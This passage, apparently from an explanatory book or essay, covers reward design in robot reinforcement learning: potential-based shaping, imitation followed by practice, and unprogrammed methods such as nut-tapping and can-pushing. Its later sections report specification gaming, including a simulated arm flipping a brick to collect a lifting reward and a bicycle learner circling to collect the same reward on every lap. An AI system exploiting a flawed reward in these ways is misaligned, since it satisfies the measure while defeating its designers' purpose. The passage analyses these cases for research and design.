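The more usual remedy is to shape the reward by also rewarding steps that seem to lead towards success. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learner that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the learner received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

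Riding in circles made sense given the reward. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and with the goal far away, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half. It was rewarded for getting closer and not penalised for moving away, so it could collect the reward for the same 40 metres on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to pay for progress without creating such a loop. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The learner then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a payment for each move from a state *s* to the next state *s*′:

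$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A move towards the goal earns the rise in potential, and a move away costs the fall.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on that paper, illustrates this with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Every move gives a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which gives 100. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A learner that steps right and then back receives the following.

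| Reward | Step right | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 extra for each step right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential-based shaping | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the learner gains a net 1 point on every round trip, so it scores highest by never reaching the goal. With the potential, it gains 3 points on the way out and loses them on the way back. Going in circles therefore loses as many points as it did before the reward was shaped, while moving towards the goal still earns an immediate reward.

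The same cancellation happens on any route. If we add up the discounted payments over *n* moves, every potential in between drops out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

A loop ends in the state where it began, so without discounting its shaping rewards sum to 0. Discounting can leave a small remainder after one loop, but later shaping rewards cancel it. If the episode's final state has a potential of 0, then whatever the robot does, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), the negative of the starting state's potential. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy before shaping is still the best afterwards.

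The guarantee holds for any potential, but a badly chosen one won't speed up learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state would be the highest return any policy can get from there, which nobody knows in advance, so designers use a rough estimate instead. In one test problem, the learner moved on a grid where each move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time, and the estimate was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

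Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of how good each state is. This explains why the method is safe: the designer's opinion is only an initial guess, which the learner can correct through experience.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Such a reward can still suit the task. The racing drones' reward for gate progress comes close to a potential between one gate and the next, but the target changes at every gate, so a drone that completes a lap returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. This is acceptable in a race because the drone is meant to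 fly laps.

The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of it. Designers of walking robots usually care as much about whether training finds any acceptable policy. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively written rewards can conflict with the behaviour designers want and, without careful tuning, produce erratic movement.

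### Instructions that return through the reward

Rewarding a robot for approaching a goal gives it a hint about the method. Designers of walking robots go much further. According to Seo and colleagues, they have traditionally used rewards with 20 or more terms, some of which "strictly prescribe how the robot should move". For example, *Humanoid-Gym* (2024) rewards the robot for following the commanded velocity, but also rewards each foot for being on the ground or in the air according to a set pattern, which an engineer could have written as an instruction.

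Seo and colleagues cut the list of reward terms to fewer than ten, adding a term only if they found it necessary. The terms in their walking reward are grouped below by what they do.

| Term | What it encourages | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Moving and turning at the commanded speed | States the goal |
| Staying alive | Not falling | States the goal |
| Action rate | No abrupt changes in the commands | Limits rough movement |
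| Torso angle | An upright trunk | Prescribes posture |
| Default pose | Joints near their standard angles | Prescribes posture |
| Foot height | Lifting the swinging foot to a certain height | Prescribes gait |
| Foot position | Feet parallel and not crossing | Prescribes gait |

Seo and colleagues describe velocity tracking as the main driver of the walking and say that they did not want to enforce a particular style. Yet more than half of the terms in their reward concern how the robot walks rather than whether it gets anywhere. Two further instructions are built into the training outside the reward. An episode ends if anything but a foot touches the ground, which rules out crawling, and the training program adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk. The researchers show that this short list of reward terms is enough for robust walking on real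 robots. They did not test removing the terms one by one, so fewer might be enough.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, come closer to a bare objective. They were looking for a reward that a robot could calculate from its own motion sensor, since a humanoid cannot easily measure its own speed without outside cameras. The main term compares the robot's forward acceleration *a* with a target *g*, both smoothed over about a quarter of a second:

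$$r^{\text{acc}}=\frac{a(2g-a)}{a_{\max}^2}=\frac{g^2-(a-g)^2}{a_{\max}^2}$$

In the second form, the reward is highest when *a* equals *g* and exactly 0 when the robot stands still, so the robot must move to earn anything from this term. At a steady walking speed the acceleration averages zero, so a second term rewards the robot for holding the commanded speed. The robot estimates its speed by adding up its accelerations.

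The remaining terms penalise falls, turning and abrupt commands, and encourage an upright trunk and an upper body near a standard pose. None of them involves the feet. In simulation, the G1 and the T1 learned to walk at about half a metre per second with 12 to 14 minutes of experience from a single robot. Bohlinger and Peters also tried giving the robot a ready-made pattern of alternating steps that the policy could adjust. In runs without mirrored experience, the G1 took 20 minutes to learn with the pattern and 21 without it, and the T1 took 18 minutes either way. The instruction made no real difference, although they ran only two trials in each condition.

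Mirrored experience and stiffer joints, which make the result of each action more predictable, did help. Without either, only half of the runs learned to walk within 83 minutes. Designers can therefore make an objective easier to learn by changing the robot or the training, without specifying how the robot should walk. Simulation still makes the method look better than it would on a real robot, because the simulated sensor has no errors, whereas a real one would drift. The robots also fell about 440 times on average during training, which Bohlinger and Peters recognise as a serious problem on real hardware.

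The objective's terms for posture and smoothness help protect the motors from jerky movements and people nearby from a lurching robot. But every such term narrows the range of methods the robot might find, and can stop it from learning the task at all. This is true whether a person or, as in some recent work, a language model writes the term.

Suppose a robot arm is rewarded for moving a cube and penalised for effort. Its early, clumsy attempts earn 0.1 for the task and lose 0.5 for effort, while standing still scores 0 on both. If the task has a weight of 0.75 and effort a weight of 0.25, the clumsy attempts total −0.05, so doing nothing is better. A skilled arm might earn 1 for the task and lose only 0.2 for effort, a total of 0.70. Skilled movement is by far the best policy, but the arm has to move clumsily before it can learn to move well, and the penalty pushes it back towards standing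 still.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, published in March, deal with this by changing the order. They split the reward into a part for the task and a part for behaviour such as smoothness and low effort:

$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{task}}+w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

In the first stage *w* is 0, and the robot trains on the task alone. When its task reward stops improving, the program gradually raises *w* to the value the designers want. It also recalculates the rewards of stored attempts with the new weight, so the robot can keep learning from them.

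On four simulated manipulation tasks with a final *w* of 0.25, this raised the success rate to 97.6 per cent, from 62.1 per cent when training used the full reward from the start. For a simulated mobile robot, the success rate averaged over several weights rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. The exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough to learn the task. Seo and colleagues similarly increase their penalties as the simulated robots learn to stay up for longer.

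Freitag and colleagues' two groups of robots ended up with the same objective but behaved differently. Training improves a policy in small steps, so the result depends on the steps taken along the way as well as on which policy scores best in the end. A designer who sees a robot standing still therefore cannot conclude that the objective favours standing still.

The method has limits. When *w* was 0.75, both groups almost never succeeded on the manipulation tasks. Freitag and colleagues also mention that an earlier three-stage version for autonomous trucks was largely ineffective. The task part of the reward can itself include shaping, so the first stage may reward more than success alone.

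### Copying first, then practising

Folding a shirt or making an espresso takes hundreds of decisions, and a robot that starts by acting at random will almost never finish. Many developers now train the robot to copy demonstrations first, then use reinforcement learning to improve on what it learned. They usually begin with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a request in words and outputs robot motions.

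The formula *q*<sup>k</sup> shows why copying and practice work well together. Suppose a task has 20 stages and copying brings the robot's chance of getting through each one to 95 per cent. The robot then completes the whole task 36 per cent of the time, which is far too unreliable for a café but provides plenty of successes to learn from. If practice raises the chance at each stage to 99 per cent, the robot completes the task 82 per cent of the time.

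Copying alone also tends to stall because errors compound. According to Physical Intelligence, a small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the demonstrations, where it is likely to make a bigger error, and so on until it fails. The company says it is not hard to get a copied policy to succeed half the time, but succeeding every time is hard, and the robot needs practice on the errors it makes.

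Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company provides it. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of one particular task. Next, the robot attempts the task on its own. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The reward is about as sparse as a reward can be:

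$$r_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\-C&\text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\-1&\text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Because *C* is large, failing is much worse than being slow. In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is minus the number of steps left, and the value function learns to predict this return.

The advantage then measures time saved or lost. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps as the robot reaches for the portafilter. Fifty steps later, the robot has a good grip and the prediction is 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it has picked the portafilter up at an awkward angle, the prediction might be 330 and the advantage −80, so the grasp is scored as a mistake before the robot has tried to insert the basket.

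Amin and colleagues label every recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage and retrain the model to imitate all of them, with the label as an extra input. The basic cycle instead raises or lowers the probability of each action directly. They always label the operators' corrections positive. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. This lets the model learn from its bad attempts without repeating them. On the same laundry data, this method led to many more folded items an hour than a version of PPO did.

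The researchers repeat the process in batches, retraining the model between rounds of practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as an advantage because engineers can use the robot itself to check whether each update has helped before they continue.

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice on the robot. The final policies had more than twice as many successes an hour at making espresso and handling a varied set of laundry, and failures fell by about half. In a factory, a robot folding cardboard boxes doubled its output after two rounds of practice, although its output dropped after the first. Each round consisted of 600 attempts on its own and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on everything except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso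 for 13 hours.

Two of the experiments used no corrections, so they give the clearest evidence of learning from outcomes. In one, the robot became 50 per cent more productive at folding T-shirts and shorts after two rounds of 300 attempts. In the other, stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up, which the copied policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

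These are the company's own results on its own tasks, and its two accounts don't quite match. The paper reports that failures halved, while Physical Intelligence's web page reports that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. If the final rate was above 90 per cent, espresso failures must have fallen from more than half of all attempts to less than a tenth, a much larger improvement than halving. The robot also still relies on people to judge its attempts, step in when things go wrong and reset the scene afterwards.

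This recipe is less likely to produce surprises than training from scratch. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores only through the randomness of its policy and the operators' interventions, so the variations it tries are close to what people have already shown it. Practice can make the robot quicker and more reliable than imitation alone, but it would probably never try a completely different way of folding a shirt, and training can only reinforce methods that have been tried.

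In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) freeze the model that learned by copying and train a small second policy that adds a correction to each of its actions. They explicitly restrict how far the robot can stray from what it has copied by keeping the corrections small at first. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In some episodes, the first model acts alone for a random number of steps before the second policy takes over, so the second policy practises from the first model's mistakes as well as from its good starts.

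Xiao and colleagues then train the large model to copy the successful episodes. In simulation, this raised the average success rate of one such model from 91.8 to 99.2 per cent. On real hardware, a two-armed robot inserted and removed a computer's graphics card for an hour without anyone resetting it. The second policy had learned to finish tasks sooner and with hardly any hesitation, but Xiao and colleagues found that its best runs were too uniform to be good training data, so they also had to include recoveries from poorer positions that the large model had reached.

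## Useful solutions that nobody specified

Robots find good methods that nobody programmed, demonstrated or rewarded step by step. It is harder to show that a method also surprised the robot's designers, because researchers seldom write down what they expect before training starts. Much of the evidence also comes from simulation, including the most extensive case, AlphaNIST, in which a simulated arm learned to drop a peg and pick it up again near one end.

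### Twenty assembly tasks and one success test

AlphaNIST takes its name from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which designed a task board to benchmark robotic assembly. The board has twenty parts to fit, including pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors. Some are 4 millimetres wide, and some fit with no clearance. As far as Zhang and colleagues know, no earlier learning system could do every task on even one of NIST's boards.

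They trained a single policy on all twenty tasks, with a reward for completed assembly and a small deduction for effort. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each task and gave each one as much simulated experience as the shared policy had. They repeated both experiments with a shaped reward, which also rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to the part and turning the part towards its final orientation. With 64,000 simulated robots, the success rates in training were as follows.

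| Training | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| Twenty separate policies (average) | 81.4% | 78.3% |

The rates cover every kind of start, including parts already halfway in, so the rates for loose parts alone are probably lower.

The separate policies' average of 81.4 per cent combines three that almost never succeeded with seventeen that must have averaged about 96 per cent. The three handled the smallest nut, a thin peg and a thin rod, and they failed mainly because the gripper has trouble picking such small parts up from the table. The shared policy learned all twenty tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience with some parts helped with others. Presumably a policy that has learned to pick up an 8-millimetre peg will also pick up a 4-millimetre one now and then, and a few successes are enough for training to get started.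 The shared policy also needed less graphics-card time, 410 hours compared with about 16,100 for the separate policies combined.

With the shaped reward, the worst of the separate policies succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the best 93.6 per cent. The extra rewards evidently helped with the hardest tasks and did some harm on the easier ones. They made the shared policy perform far worse. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that rewards for reaching and aligning favour different half-finished solutions for a nut and for a gear, whereas completed assembly means the same thing for every part.

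There may be a simpler reason. The robot collects the extra rewards at every decision, and an episode ends when the part is in place, so finishing also stops the rewards. Each had a weight of 0.01. If each measure can reach 1, then with an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds the part almost in place for a very long time earns about

$$\frac{0.01+0.01}{1-0.99}=2$$

compared with about 1 for finishing immediately. Zhang and colleagues do not report robots stalling like this, and the separate policies mostly did learn to finish, so it cannot be the whole story. But the researchers tried only one setting of the weights. Their 17.8 per cent is a result about this particular shaped reward, and other shaped rewards might do much better.

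Training with more simulated robots greatly improved the success rate. In a separate evaluation, the shared policy with the sparse reward succeeded 38.6 per cent of the time after training with 1,000 robots, 78.9 per cent with 4,000 and 97.4 per cent with 256,000. Every run had the same number of training cycles, so more robots also meant more experience. At 25 decisions a second, 1,000 robots collected about a year of practice in total, and 256,000 collected about 260 years. With the shaped reward, the success rate also rose, from about 12 per cent with 4,000 robots to 77.4 per cent with 256,000.

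The choice of starting arrangements mattered as well. Zhang and colleagues took their selection rule from *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a paper by several of the same researchers. The chance *q*<sub>i</sub> of practising from arrangement *i* depends on the policy's recent success rate from it, *p*<sub>i</sub>:

$$q_i\propto\varepsilon+\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The small number ε keeps every arrangement in use. The square root measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when *p*<sub>i</sub> is one half. If we ignore ε, an arrangement that the policy solves half the time comes up about five times as often as one it solves 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so practice concentrates on arrangements whose results vary most. When the researchers chose arrangements evenly instead, 256,000 robots reached only 84.3 per cent.

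### Tapping nuts and putting parts down

As it does with the peg, the AlphaNIST robot puts down a D-sub connector, a type of plug once common on computer monitors, and picks it up again so that the plug lines up with its socket. It turns a waterproof connector by pressing it against the board. If an M12 nut is standing on edge, the robot rolls it over until it lies flat, then sets it on its bolt. It also uses a fingertip to push a thin rod along the surface to a place where the rod is easier to lift.

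A person would usually turn a nut by holding it between finger and thumb and twisting. The robot instead taps one side of the small M4 nut repeatedly with a fingertip, gradually turning it along the thread. With the larger M16 nut, it moves its gripper around the bolt and turns the nut by fingertip contact. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues argue that a two-fingered gripper may need solutions quite unlike those that come naturally to people using their hands. This is a good argument against specifying the method, since an engineer's ideas about turning nuts come largely from using human hands.

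As with the peg, nobody demonstrated or rewarded the tapping, rolling or regrasping, so these methods are unforeseen in the first two senses. It is less clear whether anybody expected them. According to the project page, leaving the method open gives the robot room to find solutions "we might never have thought to teach", but this expresses a hope about the approach and doesn't show which solutions the designers had thought of.

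The robot's discoveries also depended partly on help from its designers. Some of the starting arrangements put a part in its grip, so it did not have to find every useful grip by chance, though it still had to learn how to get from a bad grip to a good one. The designers also limited the speed and torque of each joint to realistic values for the arm, which ruled out violent methods that would work only in a simulator.

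Zhang and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with a short series of images. They do not count how often the robot taps a nut or regrasps a peg, or test whether it succeeds less often when prevented from doing so. The images show that the policy can produce these behaviours, but not how much its 98.2 per cent success rate depends on them.

### Ten parts in any order

In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had to fit several parts in one episode. It earned the reward for success only when all the parts were in place at once, and nobody specified the order. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each number of parts and allowed 15 seconds per part. The policy for two parts succeeded 97 per cent of the time, the policy for five parts 92 per cent, and the policy for ten parts 84 per cent.

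The single-part version of this policy succeeded 99 per cent of the time. If a robot fitted each of ten parts independently at that rate, it would complete all ten in about 90 per cent of episodes (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). The observed rate was 84 per cent, so the presence of other parts seems to have reduced success only modestly.

The robot does not always finish one part before starting the next. In one run, it moves a USB connector from a distant corner to a spot nearby, fits an 8-millimetre rod, and then comes back to plug in the connector. In another, it turns an M12 nut in small steps, which keeps the gripper clear of a network connector beside the bolt. The project page shows four successful runs of ten parts each.

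Nobody demonstrated moving the USB connector closer, and the move brings no reward of its own. But if it makes the whole assembly faster or more likely to succeed, episodes that include it have higher returns on average, and training makes the move more common. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour "planning-like", a suitably cautious term, since the system has no separate planner and they did not test whether the policy had anything resembling a plan for the rod and the connector together. The policy may have learned only that distant connectors are worth bringing closer.

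The researchers have tested AlphaNIST's policy only in simulation, not on a physical board. The policy received the shapes and positions of the parts from the simulator, without the errors of real cameras. The researchers also used at most ten parts per episode, half the number on the board.

### From the simulator to real parts

A forerunner of AlphaNIST has worked on a real robot. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, describe OmniReset, a training system that introduced the varied starting arrangements. For each task, a designer specifies the object to move, where it should end up and the area in which the robot may work. A program then generates four kinds of start:

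- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is elsewhere.
- The object lies on the table with the gripper next to it or touching it.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, with the gripper next to it or touching it.

To produce the last kind, the program places the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces. It also calculates 1,000 possible grips on each object. The program does not arrange the starts in any order, so the robot has to learn to get from one kind of situation to another. Yin and colleagues found that the robot first learned to succeed from starts near the goal and then from farther and farther away, although nobody had scheduled the training that way.

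Every task used the same reward function. It rewarded the robot for succeeding, for bringing the object closer to its goal and for keeping the gripper near the object, and it penalised jerky or unsafe movement.

One task was to fit a drawer into a small cabinet. The trained robot flipped the drawer over, repeatedly if necessary, and pushed it in. It never took a firm grip on the drawer, although the obvious method is to carry it to the opening. In many of the starting positions, the robot already had a firm grip. In another task, it picked up a table leg, pressed it against the table to get a better grip, and screwed it into its hole.

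Neither method came from a demonstration. The reward favoured moving the drawer towards the cabinet, so it partly rewarded pushing as a step, but it did not reward flipping, nor pressing the leg against the table. Yin and colleagues describe the general level of dexterity as surprising but do not say which of these methods they had not expected. Two of the group, Patrick Yin and Octi Zhang, went on to work on AlphaNIST. They had seen the table leg result in March, so by October they were probably not surprised when a robot pressed a connector against a board to turn it.

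In simulation, Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that learned partly from demonstrations, each with 100 successful examples. OmniReset did much better when objects could start anywhere in a wide area, and kept succeeding after pushes that caused the other methods to fail. The other robots may have done worse because of the demonstrations or because they practised from a narrower range of starts, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

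The simulated policy knew the exact position of every object, which a real robot does not know. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated runs and trained a second policy to copy them using only camera images and the robot's own measurements. They then ran this second policy on a real arm without further training. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports a similar transfer for three tasks from the NIST board, with a separate policy for each. The table shows the success rates for both. "First try" means roughly that the robot did not have to drop the part or repeat the insertion.

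| System and task | Simulation, exact positions | Simulation, camera images | Real robot | Real robot, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniReset: peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 22% |
| OmniReset: table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| OmniReset: drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet*: nut on bolt | 90% | 89% | 38% | 13% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet*: rod in hole | 96% | 93% | 61% | 29% |
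| *A Balanced Data Diet*: gear on shaft | 96% | 96% | 94% | 76% |

Real robots can therefore carry out methods that nobody specified. The gear policy pushed the gear against its shaft to turn it the right way, and the nut policy flipped the nut over. The robots also relied on retries, which nobody had programmed, as with the bar-fitting robot in the first section. About three quarters of OmniReset's successes with the real peg and about two thirds of those with the nut came after at least one failed try.

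Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real robot. OmniReset's camera policy did better with the real peg than with the simulated one, but its success rate with the drawer fell from 84 per cent in simulation to 15 per cent on the real robot. The drawer task also had the oddest method. Flipping and pushing an object may depend more on exact friction than carrying it does. If so, unusual methods would tend to transfer badly, but one drawer is not enough to establish that.

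Yin and colleagues also trained a policy on 100 real demonstrations of each task, and it succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the other policy learned from 80,000 runs.

The gear and nut policies may have had more guidance than *A Balanced Data Diet* suggests. The paper describes their reward as a success test with small added terms, the same for every assembly task. But Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, write that the system kept some task-specific rewards for grasping and the gripper. If so, the reward may have influenced how the robots held their parts, though apparently not the flipping or the pushing.

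### Pushing where people had shown grasping

A robot that first copies people and then practises usually stays close to what they showed it. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model called OpenVLA-OFT on tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated exercises for two-armed robots. In one task, the robot has to move a can beside a pot. The researchers gave the model 1,000 demonstrations, all of which show the robot grasping the can, carrying it over and putting it down.

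After copying these demonstrations, the model succeeded in 28.1 per cent of its attempts. It then practised in 1,000 simulated scenes, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its success rate rose to 61.2 per cent, and it had begun to push the can into place without grasping it. Li and colleagues saw the same change in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another, though success rose less, from 37.5 to 45.3 per cent on the left and from 28.7 to 37.5 per cent on the right. They named the behaviour "pushcut", for a shortcut that uses pushing.

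They attribute the behaviour to the reward, which is the same for pushing and grasping if the can ends up in the right place. A shaped reward with a bonus for a firm grip would have made training less likely to favour pushing. The equal reward explains why training kept the behaviour, but not how it first appeared. Perhaps a fumbled grasp sometimes nudged the can into position, and training reinforced that movement.

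Li and colleagues also changed the training to encourage variety. They removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. They made the model's actions more random, let unlikely actions become common more quickly, and discarded groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed. These last three changes each improved success on another set of simulated tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

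The model still needed demonstrations. Without any, it never succeeded at any of five tasks, and practice did not help because every attempt earned 0. With 100 demonstrations, practice raised its success rate at moving the can from 9.4 to 51.6 per cent. On a task that involved picking up two bottles, practice after 100 demonstrations raised the rate from 1.2 to only 4.3 per cent.

The demonstrations of the task did not include pushing, and the reward did not single it out. Li and colleagues write that they observed the new patterns "surprisingly", so by their own account the method was unforeseen in all three senses. The surprise is modest, since people commonly push cans when clearing a table. The underlying model had also already learned from large collections of robot recordings, some of which may have included pushing, so the method may not have been new to the model.

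We can't credit the whole gain from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent to pushing either, because practice also improved tasks in which Li and colleagues mention no new method. Across twelve tasks, the average rate rose from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent.

Li and colleagues then used two real arms to test policies trained in simulation, with 50 trials for each of four other tasks. The average success rate rose from 17.5 per cent for the copied policy to 38.5 per cent after practice. Stacking bowls improved from 38 to 70 per cent and pressing a bell from 30 to 60, while picking up a bottle improved only from 0 to 14. The practice therefore carried over to real arms, but they do not report any pushing in these trials, so the evidence for the new method comes from different tasks.

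### Walking without feet, and Move 37

An older experiment with a real robot produced a much clearer surprise. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, published in Nature, Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret (2015) gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 ways to walk. They built the repertoire in simulation by evolutionary search, which makes random changes to existing gaits and keeps the ones that score well. The program sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest it found in each category.

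The researchers then damaged the physical robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried a gait from the repertoire that it predicted would be fast and measured its actual speed. It used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits, then tried another, repeating this until it found one that was good enough. It usually recovered in under two minutes, without diagnosing the damage or having a recovery routine for a missing leg.

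One category was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground, and the researchers had assumed it would stay empty. The search filled it with a simulated robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. Nobody had programmed this gait, demonstrated it or rewarded it as an intermediate step. But the search looked for the fastest gait in every category, however unpromising, so it kept this one even though ordinary gaits were available. A robot trained only to walk fast might never have tried it.

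The standard comparison for surprises of this kind is Move 37, from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who were there. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match to the others stopped talking for a moment. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, but human players were unlikely to have taught it this move, and its reward was for winning. The surprise was public and immediate, and it came from people who knew the game extremely well. Threading small nuts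 with a two-fingered gripper has no comparable body of experts, so if a robot found an equivalent of Move 37, the only witnesses might be the people who built it.

### What collections of surprises can show

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 such cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers themselves, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), in which Lehman and colleagues gathered similar stories about evolutionary search that researchers had mostly shared in conversation. Both collections are valuable because the people who ran an experiment can report what they expected, which the published paper often leaves out.

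Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but their 26 cases can't establish that. Calculating a rate would also require the number of training runs that produced nothing unexpected, and people don't submit anecdotes about those runs. The 26 cases could have come from a thousand runs or from many millions.

Selection might also make surprises seem rarer than they are. Dharna and colleagues note that most of the surprises in their collection were problems that researchers had to fix before running the experiment again. Presumably many others were fixed and forgotten, or went unnoticed because researchers looked only at the success rate. The true rate of surprises could therefore be lower or higher than a reader of the anecdotes would guess.

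The robot papers have a milder version of this problem, since researchers choose which behaviours to show. It would be fairly easy to measure how often robots use unexpected methods. Before training, the designers could list every method they expect. Someone else could then watch a random sample of attempts and count those that used another method. For a simulated system such as AlphaNIST, which can easily produce thousands of attempts, this would mostly take an observer's time. Blocking an unexpected method and measuring how much the success rate falls would show whether the method was useful or merely odd.

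A method can also work well on average but be unattractive to the person responsible for the result. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. One of its openings leaves Germany badly exposed if France attacks. The expert player Markus Zijlstra suspects that copying it would improve his average results, but he dislikes the thought of ruining a game he would otherwise have done well in.

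Reinforcement learning normally maximises an average, *J*, so it can favour a method that occasionally causes damage. If a robot's new method saves a second on every assembly but breaks a connector once in a thousand, training will favour it unless the reward penalises the breakage heavily enough. Similarly, a learned controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists agreed that it had found a new strategy, but asked the researchers not to use it again because it put too much strain on the machine.

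## Solutions that meet the objective but not its purpose

The search that found nut-tapping and can-pushing uses only the reward, not what the designers intended. If the reward is flawed, the same search can find a useless or harmful method.

### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so the researchers added rewards for steps along the way. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 when its fingers reach the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. It makes up to 150 decisions per attempt and receives the reward for its current state after each one.

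The reward for lifting depends on the assumption, which the researchers wrote beside it, that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay also from DeepMind, identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick puts this face on top, so the arm could raise it without picking the brick up.

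Flipping the brick probably earned less reward than stacking it would have. Popov and colleagues do not give the faulty formula, but with the published reward values, an arm that flipped the brick at decision 30 and then stood still would collect 0.25 points for each of the remaining 120 decisions, or 30 points. An arm that finished the stack at decision 60 would collect about 90 points from then on. But a clumsy arm can flip a brick by accident and will hardly ever stack one that way, so training could reinforce flipping long before the arm first stacked the bricks.

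Measuring the height from the brick's lowest point would have removed the incentive to flip the brick, because that point is on the table whichever way up the brick lies. Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing the finished stack more fully: the upper brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the lower brick. They point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

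Popov and colleagues ran into two other problems with the same reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the reward for grasping but was no use for stacking. In the other, it picked the brick up correctly but didn't stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Suppose an attempt to stack succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt earns nothing more. Holding the brick up earns 0.25 per decision and attempting to stack earns *p* on average, so the attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is above one quarter. Early in training, the arm's chance of success is much lower, so it learns to keep holding the brick.

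The researchers fixed these problems, and their trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials. In a final experiment, they dropped the rewards for intermediate steps and rewarded only the finished stack. This was enough to train a policy when attempts started from positions that an already trained arm had passed through.

### Falling creatures and a circling boat

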